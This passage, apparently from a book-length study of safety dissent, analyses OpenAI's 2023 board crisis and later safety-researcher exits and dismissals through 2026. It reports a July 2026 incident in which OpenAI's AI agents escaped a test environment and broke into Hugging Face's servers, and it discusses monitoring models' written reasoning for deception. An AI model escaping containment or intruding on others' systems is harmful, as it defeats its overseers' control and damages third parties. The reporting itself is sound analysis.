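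Shultz took his concerns to Holmes and later sent her a long email about them. Her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, sent an insulting reply, and Shultz resigned in April 2014. Cheung also complained to Balwani and left at about the same time. They then appealed to Shultz's grandfather George, a former US secretary of state who sat on the company's board, but he believed Holmes. Few dissenters have such easy access to a director, but it made no difference because he admired Holmes and could not judge the chemistry himself.

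Shultz and Cheung achieved more by taking their concerns outside the company, but they suffered for it. Both talked to Carreyrou, whose first article on Theranos appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2015. The company's lawyers threatened to sue them, and Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence. Cheung also wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories. Its inspectors found practices that put patients in immediate danger, and Theranos voided two years of results from its machines. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but not patients.

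### When an objection to means threatens the end

At Theranos, an objection to the means was also an objection to the whole enterprise. If the machines could not test blood reliably, there was no product, so Holmes could not concede the point and carry on as before. The Challenger engineers may have faced a milder version of this problem. They thought they were only asking to wait for a warmer day, but a 53°F limit would have ruled out launches on many winter mornings while NASA was trying to fly more often every year.

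Managers may therefore react less to the subject of an objection than to how much of the goal they would have to give up. This inference rests on a few cases and does not fit all of them. The bomb project could easily have provided proper safety devices for stacking uranium, and Wilson's complaint failed mainly because nobody had the job of following it up. Rabi and Bacher, by contrast, won a concession on something Groves cared about a great deal. They had leverage because they could stay away. The Thiokol engineers had none, and neither did Shultz and Cheung until they found a reporter and a regulator.

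In an AI lab, someone who says "this test isn't good enough" might be asking for another week or arguing that the lab should never release the model.

### Warnings that turned out to be wrong

People remember these organisations because a city burned, two shuttles broke up and a famous company collapsed. Commissions of inquiry rarely examine an organisation that hears a warning and fixes the fault. NASA did stop launches for safety, and it called off Challenger's the day before the disaster, after trouble with a hatch handle and then strong crosswinds. Nobody has published a count of how many objections shuttle engineers raised, how many managers accepted, and how many of the accepted and rejected objections were right.

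Hindsight is also unreliable because it makes correct warnings stand out. The O-ring engineers and the Theranos whistleblowers were right. Szilard's petition is harder to judge, because historians still argue about whether Japan would have surrendered without the bombs.

In 1942, before Los Alamos opened, Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the Earth's atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the concern seriously enough to travel to Michigan to tell Compton, and Bethe's calculations soon showed that such a fire was practically impossible. If Oppenheimer had dismissed the concern, the 1945 test would have gone the same way, and people might now praise him for not letting it delay the work.

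## What does OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 show?

In November 2023 four directors of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, acting on complaints from two of his senior executives. Theranos's directors, by contrast, had believed Elizabeth Holmes over the employees who complained about her. Altman got his job back five days later, after nearly everyone at the company threatened to leave. No other frontier lab's board has publicly tried to remove a founder, and a trial in 2026 brought out a good deal of evidence about why these directors tried and why they failed.

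### A board that answered to the mission

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but in 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money and offer employees a financial stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. OpenAI (2019) announced a cap on what investors and employees could earn, which for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. All investors and employees also signed an agreement that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

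OpenAI's directors had a legal duty to the mission, so they had to ask whether Altman was helping to make artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. An ordinary board can keep a chief executive it distrusts if he is making the shareholders rich. According to Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, an expert witness at the 2026 trial, said that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission.

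In principle, the directors could even let the company fail if that would serve humanity better. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had once described the mission in a way that allows for this, saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Critics of the company quote him in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. None of those three owned a stake in the company.

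### Five days

Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to dismiss Altman on 16 November, and he learned of it in a call the next day. In its public announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

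The board had also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to keep his other job. Instead he told staff, "Based on today's news, I quit" (Fortune, *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO*, 2023). By the end of Friday, three senior researchers and dozens of other employees had also resigned, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a meeting that weekend where Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain Altman's dismissal or resign. Otherwise, the executives would quit. Meanwhile, employees, including Murati, were posting the same sentence on X: "OpenAI is nothing without its people".

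On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee who wanted to join them.

On Monday staff published a letter telling the board that the way it had dismissed Altman had "undermined our mission and company". They complained that the board had given them no written evidence, and called for every director to resign, two new independent directors to be appointed, and Altman and Brockman to be reinstated. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and "imminently" join Microsoft. Nearly 500 people had signed when Neowin published the text in *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.

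Accounts of the crisis give different totals because the number of signatures rose throughout Monday. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported more than 500 on Monday morning. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725 out of about 770 employees. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

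Sutskever was one of the signatories. He had voted for the dismissal four days earlier, but now wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in it.

The other three directors held out for another day and then agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him, Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, an economist. In a message to the staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote, "We didn't lose a single employee," and gave them "top marks" for their judgement.

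### What the directors had been told

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published the following March, they found that the old board's statement had accurately given its reasons for dismissing Altman. They found that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers thought the directors had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had hurried, had not warned the important people affected, and had given Altman no chance to respond.

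Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024). But OpenAI kept the full report private, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. Taylor was not a neutral client, because the staff letter had suggested him as a new director, though that does not make the findings wrong.

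Much more about the crisis became public in the spring of 2026, when a jury in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. Musk's lawyers used Altman's 2023 dismissal to attack his honesty.

Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering proof of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", which he put into a 52-page document at the board's request. He had also discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He said he nevertheless signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

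Toner said the directors had responded to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, not to any one event. She had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she concluded Altman did not want to help the board oversee him.

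Two of the directors' examples involved safety reviews. According to Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had run a trial of GPT-4 in India without the committee's consent.

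Murati gave a similar example from inside the company, as Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had exempted a new model from review by OpenAI's deployment safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had been the company's general counsel, but his account differed. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she answered "No". She sent the model to the safety board anyway, to be safe.

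Musk's lawyer went further, claiming that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. If that was the model Murati meant, her testimony contradicts this claim. By her account, the safeguard worked, but only because she did not rely on what Altman told her.

Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer said that people Altman had done business with called him a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)).

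The court never decided who was right about any of this. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims.

The witnesses against Altman had reasons to dislike him. Sutskever and Murati now run rival companies, and Toner lost her board seat when he returned. But they spoke under oath, and Sutskever wrote his 52 pages while he still worked for Altman and had much to lose. Three people in different positions also said Altman habitually told different people different things. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the directors had serious grounds for distrust, even if not every incident is certain.

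### Why did they sign?

The people who resigned on Friday are better evidence of devotion to Altman than the letter, which many people took as proof of it. *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk to get Sam Altman* (Carter, 2023) reports that some signers said they were on work visas, which they could lose if they had to quit, and treats this as a sign of how much loyalty Altman inspired. But the people who resigned on Friday left before Microsoft had promised anyone a job. Signing on Monday was less risky, because the signers had somewhere to go if they carried out their threat to leave at once, and they would not have to leave at all if the board gave in.

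Nearly all of the letter criticizes the directors for secrecy, bad faith and incompetence, and it contains no praise of Altman. Somebody who disliked him could have signed it out of anger at how the board had behaved. Murati, who had similar objections, testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", and that she had wanted Altman to stay although she thought he was deceptive and "creating chaos" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)).

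The signers may also have acted out of devotion to the mission, since they accused the board of harming it. They were especially upset that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This could well be true under the Charter. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that after Altman's dismissal the board met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership.

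The directors treated the company as a means to the mission, while the employees who signed the letter seem to have treated the two as nearly the same thing. Earlier research on loyalty distinguishes attachment to a cause from attachment to an employer, and the letter mostly expresses attachment to an employer. The signers called OpenAI "the company we work for and cherish" and threatened to go to Microsoft, which had no charter giving it a duty to humanity.

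Even so, a safety researcher could have signed for the sake of the mission. If nearly all her colleagues were about to leave for Microsoft, she could do more good there than at a nearly empty OpenAI.

OpenAI's employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Abrams and Williams (2023), in *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership*, mention in a single line that Altman's dismissal had left this deal "essentially dead". The company had about 100 employees when it introduced its capped shares in 2019 and about 770 by the crisis, so at least 87% of the 770 had joined after it began offering them.

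The sale gave many employees a strong reason to want Altman back, but a weaker one to sign. Suppose an engineer expects to make $1 million from the sale, and her signature raises the chance that it goes ahead by a tenth of a percentage point. The signature is then worth:

0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000

That is enough reason to sign a letter when signing has no downside, but not much reason to risk a visa. The same is true of signing to save the mission, because one name out of 770 makes little difference to the outcome. But someone who signs to show loyalty, or to avoid looking disloyal, gets the full benefit from her own signature even if it doesn't affect the outcome.

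Sutskever's case doesn't fit a simple story about money. His stake was worth about $7 billion in May 2026, when investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. If he held the same fraction in 2023, it was worth roughly $700 million at the price of the planned share sale:

$7 billion × 86 / 852 ≈ $0.7 billion

Ilya Sutskever put the value of his OpenAI shares at risk when he voted to dismiss Altman, so greed can't explain the vote. Fear for his shares may have played some part in his later decision to sign the employee letter calling for Altman's return.

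There is less direct evidence of pressure to sign. The Irish Times, citing people familiar with the situation, reported that staff put increasing pressure on Sutskever over the weekend to change sides. His case was unusual because his vote had caused the crisis. Ordinary employees faced a subtler problem, because senior managers had signed. Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Murati's name came first on the list. Once 747 people had signed, only 23 had not. If Altman returned, he or anyone else with the list could identify those 23.

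Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, was one of the few who didn't sign the letter calling for the board to resign. But he too thought it should, according to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a blog post about his dispute with the company. Murati and Sutskever signed, although both had complained to the board about Altman.

### How a few enthusiasts can produce 747 signatures

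In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model of how people join in when they can see what others are doing. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before they will. His standard example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Now two people are rioting, so the third joins, and eventually all 100 do.

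If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least one more rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe one as a violent mob and the other as a peaceful gathering with one troublemaker.

If F(n) is the number of people whose threshold is n or lower, then n people acting will lead to F(n) people acting in the next round. The process stops when:

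F(n) = n

In the original crowd, F(0) is 1, F(1) is 2, and so on, so the riot grows until it reaches 100 people. In the altered crowd, F(0) and F(1) are both 1, so the riot stops at one person.

A letter works the same way when colleagues can watch the signatures being added. Suppose two hypothetical companies each have 770 employees and a founder whom the board has just dismissed.

| Employees' private view | Will sign once | Company A | Company B |
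|---|---|---|---|
| Want the founder back | Anyone asks | 200 | 150 |
| Mildly in favour | 200 have signed | 300 | 350 |
| Indifferent or opposed, but afraid to stand out | 500 have signed | 247 | 247 |
| Will never sign | – | 23 | 23 |
| **Final signatures** | | **747** | **150** |

At company A, the 200 enthusiasts sign first, then the 300 who are mildly in favour, then the 247 who are afraid. At company B, 50 of the enthusiasts are slightly less keen, so the letter never reaches 200 signatures and nobody else joins. Opinion at the two companies is nearly the same, but company A's founder appears to have everyone's support and company B's only that of a small clique.

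A third company, where 747 people adore the founder and would sign even with no one watching, would also produce 747 signatures. The total is therefore a poor guide to what the signers think. Nobody held a secret ballot, which would have been a much better one.

The number of signatures at OpenAI rose from nearly 500 to 747 within a day, as it would if hesitant people were waiting for others to sign. It would also have risen if all the signers had decided on Friday and read their messages at different times. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need the time of each signature and some idea of what each signer knew by then. The basic model also treats all signatures alike, but Sutskever's probably persuaded more people than a new recruit's, because it suggested that even someone who had voted for the dismissal no longer believed in it.

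On this model, the last 200 signatures are weak evidence of support for Altman, because by then signing was easiest and refusing was riskiest. The model gives no reason to think that OpenAI's staff secretly opposed him, since most people who sign in a cascade of this kind, including the early signers, can be sincere.

### Was it a dispute about safety?

Most accounts don't support the simple story that a cautious board tried to slow down a reckless chief executive and his staff chose speed. WilmerHale found that neither product safety nor the pace of development was behind the board's decision. An internal memo from that weekend attributed it to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Even Murati, who had the most specific story about a safety review, called her criticism "completely management related". However, Hetzner and Ivanova cite anonymous sources who told Bloomberg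 that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to sell AI products and how to limit the harm to the public.

The directors' evidence does include safety matters. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the use of GPT-4 in India as one of the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building artificial general intelligence safely.

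These accounts can all be true. A board can conclude that it can't rely on what its chief executive says about the company's models even if it objects to none of them, and OpenAI's directors seem to have done so. No director is known to have argued that a particular product had to be stopped, so the dismissal does not meet the strict definition of safety dissent. But a board that gets false reports about safety reviews can't judge the danger of the next release, even if every release so far was harmless.

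Trust matters more at an AI lab than at a company that builds bridges, because safety tests leave so much to interpretation that directors depend heavily on the people who summarise the results. Toner told the court that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether they were safe.

The directors didn't tell the staff about the safety committee or India, so few of the signers had heard a safety warning they could weigh. They were rejecting an unexplained decision by people most of them hardly knew, and the letter shows how little they trusted the board. It is poor evidence that OpenAI's employees cared more about money or Altman than about safety, though it is often cited for that.

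### Why the directors lost

The directors had a 52-page document but gave the public only one sentence of reasons. They may have wanted to protect Murati and Sutskever, who had supplied much of their evidence, or to avoid a lawsuit. But most of the staff took their silence as a sign that they had no real evidence.

A small calculation suggests why. Suppose that after hearing about the dismissal, an employee thinks there is a 20% chance that Altman seriously misled the board. She expects that a board with good evidence would keep quiet about it 30% of the time, and that a board without any would have nothing to show 95% of the time. When the weekend passes without an explanation, the chance falls to about 7%:

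(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.07

A colleague who already distrusted Altman and started at 60% would still be at 32%. The same silence therefore hurts a board much more when the staff trust the founder. If the employee had understood that directors often have to protect their sources, and so would stay quiet 90% of the time even with good evidence, her estimate would have barely changed from 20%.

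The directors were formally in charge, but like the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, they had to prove their case to people who doubted it. Altman did not have to prove his, because many employees had watched him run the company through its greatest success. In Weber's terms, the directors had legal authority, but Altman's authority was charismatic, so he kept his following after they removed him.

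Still, charisma does not explain all of this. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, argues that Microsoft forced the board to give in by guaranteeing a job to anyone who wanted to leave. Hirschman would have expected the offer to work, because it made the threat to leave credible. Without it, 747 people would have had to find new jobs individually, and the board could have waited for them to back down. But the Irish Times reported that the three remaining directors were prepared to test the threat even with the offer in place.

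A well-liked but ordinary chief executive might also have come back, given the same offer and share sale. Devotion to Altman probably mattered most on the first day, when Brockman and the researchers quit before there was an offer or a letter.

The slogan on X also accurately described who had power. The nonprofit had the right to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't build or run a model without the staff. Its directors could have shut the company down, and may even have been right that this was compatible with their duty, but they couldn't keep it going against the wishes of nearly everyone who worked there.

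Perhaps the directors' worst mistake was acting without anyone inside the company who would defend their decision. Murati could have defended it, because she had told board members about her doubts, knew about the disputed safety review, and had worked with the staff for years. The directors made her interim chief executive but apparently never secured her support. She replied "Sam this is very bad" when Altman texted her during the crisis to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction.

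## What has happened to people who objected at OpenAI since 2023?

Sam Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023 with the support, at least formally, of nearly all its staff. Over the next three years, many of the company's safety researchers left, some with public complaints, and OpenAI dismissed several others. Their cases are the best public record of how the company treats safety dissent, but they usually show what people objected to more clearly than what changed as a result.

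### The Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who ran the company's alignment research, led the team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, to use over the four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounds because it was based on OpenAI's computing capacity in July 2023, not its future capacity. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units then, gave the team 20, and doubled its total every year. The team's share would fall to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three, even with the promise kept. Fortune later reported that the team never got even the promised amount.

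Leike resigned in May 2024, in the same week as Sutskever. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for a long time, and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported his complaint that safety had lost out to new products. Leike had therefore tried internal voice first, and combined exit with public voice when it failed. (Sutskever made no such complaint when he left.)

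Leike wrote in a post that leaving was "one of the hardest things I have ever done" because the work was so urgent (quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*). Hirschman had predicted that people who fear their organisation's mistakes would find it hard to leave.

Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do, but OpenAI did not rebuild the team. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on the team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the company was splitting it up and merging it into other teams. OpenAI said this would build safety more deeply into work across its research.

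More people left afterward. Fortune (2024) listed eight, including John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over the alignment work after Leike. Daniel Kokotajlo had quit that April and refused to sign an exit agreement limiting what he could say. He told the magazine that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term dangers of AI had left. He thought each had given up independently.

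William Saunders, another former member of the team, used to ask himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the *Titanic*. His answer was that he did not want to work for "the Titanic of AI", as Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*.

Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, much as the Nigerian railway's most demanding shippers had switched to lorries.

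### Brundage and the burden of proof

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready for it, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He said he was leaving mainly to publish more freely and work more independently. OpenAI said it supported his decision. It disbanded his AGI Readiness team and reassigned its members.

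Brundage noticed a danger and raised it, and if he was right about the leaders, they agreed with him. In that case, his warning got past most of the obstacles that stop safety objections, but agreeing with him did not commit the leaders to any particular action.

He made a sharper objection after he left. In March 2025 OpenAI published an account of its approach to safety, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company said it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap, and had therefore treated early models, such as GPT-2, with a caution "disproportionate to their apparent power". GPT-2 was a 2019 language model that OpenAI at first withheld. The company now expected gradual progress, so it would release each system and use what it learned to make the next one safer, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

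Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, said this account was inaccurate. OpenAI had released the model in stages and learned from each, so the caution was a kind of iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), he also argued that the new account supported releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The Challenger engineers had faced the same burden of proof. But by then Brundage no longer worked at OpenAI, so he had no vote there and could not threaten to resign.

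Steven Adler, another safety researcher, announced his departure in January 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, reports that Adler called the race between labs a "very risky gamble". OpenAI could have given Leike more computing power, but it could not have ended this race alone.

### February 2026

In September 2024 OpenAI created a small Mission Alignment team, led by the researcher Joshua Achiam, to help staff and the public understand the company's mission. It disbanded the team in February 2026, reassigned its members and made Achiam chief futurist. The company described this as routine reorganisation. No member publicly complained of retaliation, so the team's end is not evidence that OpenAI punishes dissenters.

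But it was the third such team OpenAI had broken up in 21 months. Moving safety staff into other teams could help dissent by giving doubters on more teams a potential ally, and having an ally made a large difference in Asch's experiments. It could also weaken dissent, because each specialist then works for a manager with a product to launch and no longer works every day with colleagues who shared their doubts.

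That same week, the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She had written in the *New York Times* that the plan could lead to users being manipulated. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) includes her departure among several.

KFGO, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed letting ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Her dismissal after she objected doesn't show which account is right, because someone who objects to a product can also commit misconduct, and an employer can look for misconduct as a reason to remove a critic.

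### Three dismissals in October 2026

The most closely documented dispute arose from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

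OpenAI said Korbak, Wang and Balesni had mishandled sensitive information by not following its procedures, and had broken the trust its work required. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material had gone to an outside safety organisation. A week later the researchers published a four-page letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time.

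OpenAI responded the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It did not give details or connect the dismissals to METR.

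The researchers have been more specific, so the public knows the individual disputes mainly from them.

| Researcher | Conduct in dispute | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | What he shared with outsiders while working on an agreement between labs | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and understood that senior leaders supported the work |
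| Wang | Opening a sensitive email meant for an executive | She had been given access for recruiting, opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes |

Balesni worked on whether people can monitor what models are thinking. Many models write out their reasoning step by step, and researchers read it for signs of deception or other bad behaviour. Some new designs could make the reasoning much harder to read, and Balesni wanted the labs to agree on limits to them. On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about such concerns at OpenAI. The three denied being its source and said the article had damaged their efforts to get an agreement.

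Neither side disputes that safety staff dealt with outsiders, but the two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI calls its policies clear, whereas Korbak and colleagues say the company was still developing them during the METR investigation. Dated copies of the policies, along with the researchers' messages to their managers, could probably settle much of this.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for strict rules, because rivals and foreign governments want its secrets and a leak can do harm even when the researcher meant well. The company may also have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing evidence against former employees. If it did find several violations by each person, the letter may not describe all of them.

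The researchers have a reasonable case too. METR could not investigate unless someone gave it information. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. If so, the company's public statements leave out something important. Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, took a middle position. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, quotes him as saying that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information these three had allegedly mishandled mattered a great deal.

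In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said, in an account Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*, that he had sent outside researchers a planning document with the sensitive parts removed, and that the company was actually angry about a memo he had written warning the board about poor security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

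The two disputes could be similar for reasons other than retaliation. Safety researchers often need advice from outsiders, while engineers who make the chatbot faster seldom do. Safety staff would therefore probably break OpenAI's rules more often, and be punished more often, even if the company enforced them evenly. A fair test would compare how OpenAI punished similar breaches by staff who had and had not raised safety objections, but the company has not published those figures.

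The dismissals could discourage dissent even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Suppose a researcher wants to discuss ten problems with an outside expert, and company policy forbids one of those conversations. If she can't tell which one, each carries a one in ten chance of breaking the rules, and she may decide to have none, even though nine are allowed. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside organisations.

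The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. Instead, in November the company announced agreements with METR and three other embedded assessors. Altman had promised such access in September, before the dismissals, so we can't credit the letter for it.

### Robinson on trial and error

David Robinson published his resignation essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, two days after the news of the dismissals. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the two. In his three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson had helped draft its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches.

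A year and a half after Brundage argued about iterative deployment, Robinson criticized the same method. He called it trial and error and wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow in scale as the systems become more capable.

Whether he is right depends on how fast the company learns. Suppose the chance of a serious failure is 20% this year and the harm from one would be 10 units, so the expected harm is 2. If lessons from past failures halve the chance every year, but more capable models triple the harm, expected harm rises anyway:

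year 2: 0.10 × 30 = 3

year 3: 0.05 × 90 = 4.5

If the harm grew by only half each year, expected harm would fall to 1.5 and then to about 1.1. OpenAI's method makes sense in that case, and it also reveals problems that no laboratory test would have found. But it can't work for a failure so severe that there is no chance to try again.

Robinson wanted AI labs to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of protection and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. But borrowing such expertise may not prevent disasters, since NASA had plenty of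 people who knew how to keep aircraft safe and still lost two shuttles.

According to the Chinese account, Robinson also said that people at OpenAI were so busy rushing from launch to launch that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes, and he concluded that the pressure for safety had to come from outside. Lack of time is a different obstacle from fear or awe of a founder. Employees may feel free to raise a large objection but never have time to develop it, much as Feynman said he had been too busy at Los Alamos to think about why he was there.

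OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down" (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) supports this, reporting that OpenAI had recently cancelled a model after safety tests revealed problems and had stopped training its most advanced models.

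Within about a week, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and cancelled a launch for safety reasons. A company that simply ignored danger would not have cancelled the launch. OpenAI may respond better to a failed test, which is hard to dispute, than to a person who says the whole method is wrong. That would fit Robinson's complaint, but one cancelled launch is not enough evidence to establish it.

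### Dissent in the mission's name

The three dismissed researchers wrote as if they still cared about OpenAI. They said its mission "has been central to our lives", called themselves "immensely proud" to have worked there, and praised the openness they had experienced there. They urged their former colleagues to keep holding the company to its mission, and ended with the November 2023 slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people."

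Employees posted that sentence in 2023 to get Altman back, and the three used it in 2026 to criticise the company he runs. It suits both purposes because it doesn't mention him. Someone who joined the revolt for the sake of her colleagues or the mission could repeat the slogan three years later without having changed her mind.

This is close to what Packer's normative conflict model predicts, since the three presented their dismissal as damage to OpenAI's purpose and culture. They also quoted statements by the company's leaders, including Altman's promise of access for outside evaluators and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's statement about the dangers of models that people can't monitor. A shared mission lets dissenters ask leaders to act on beliefs those leaders have already stated, without first having to win an argument about values.

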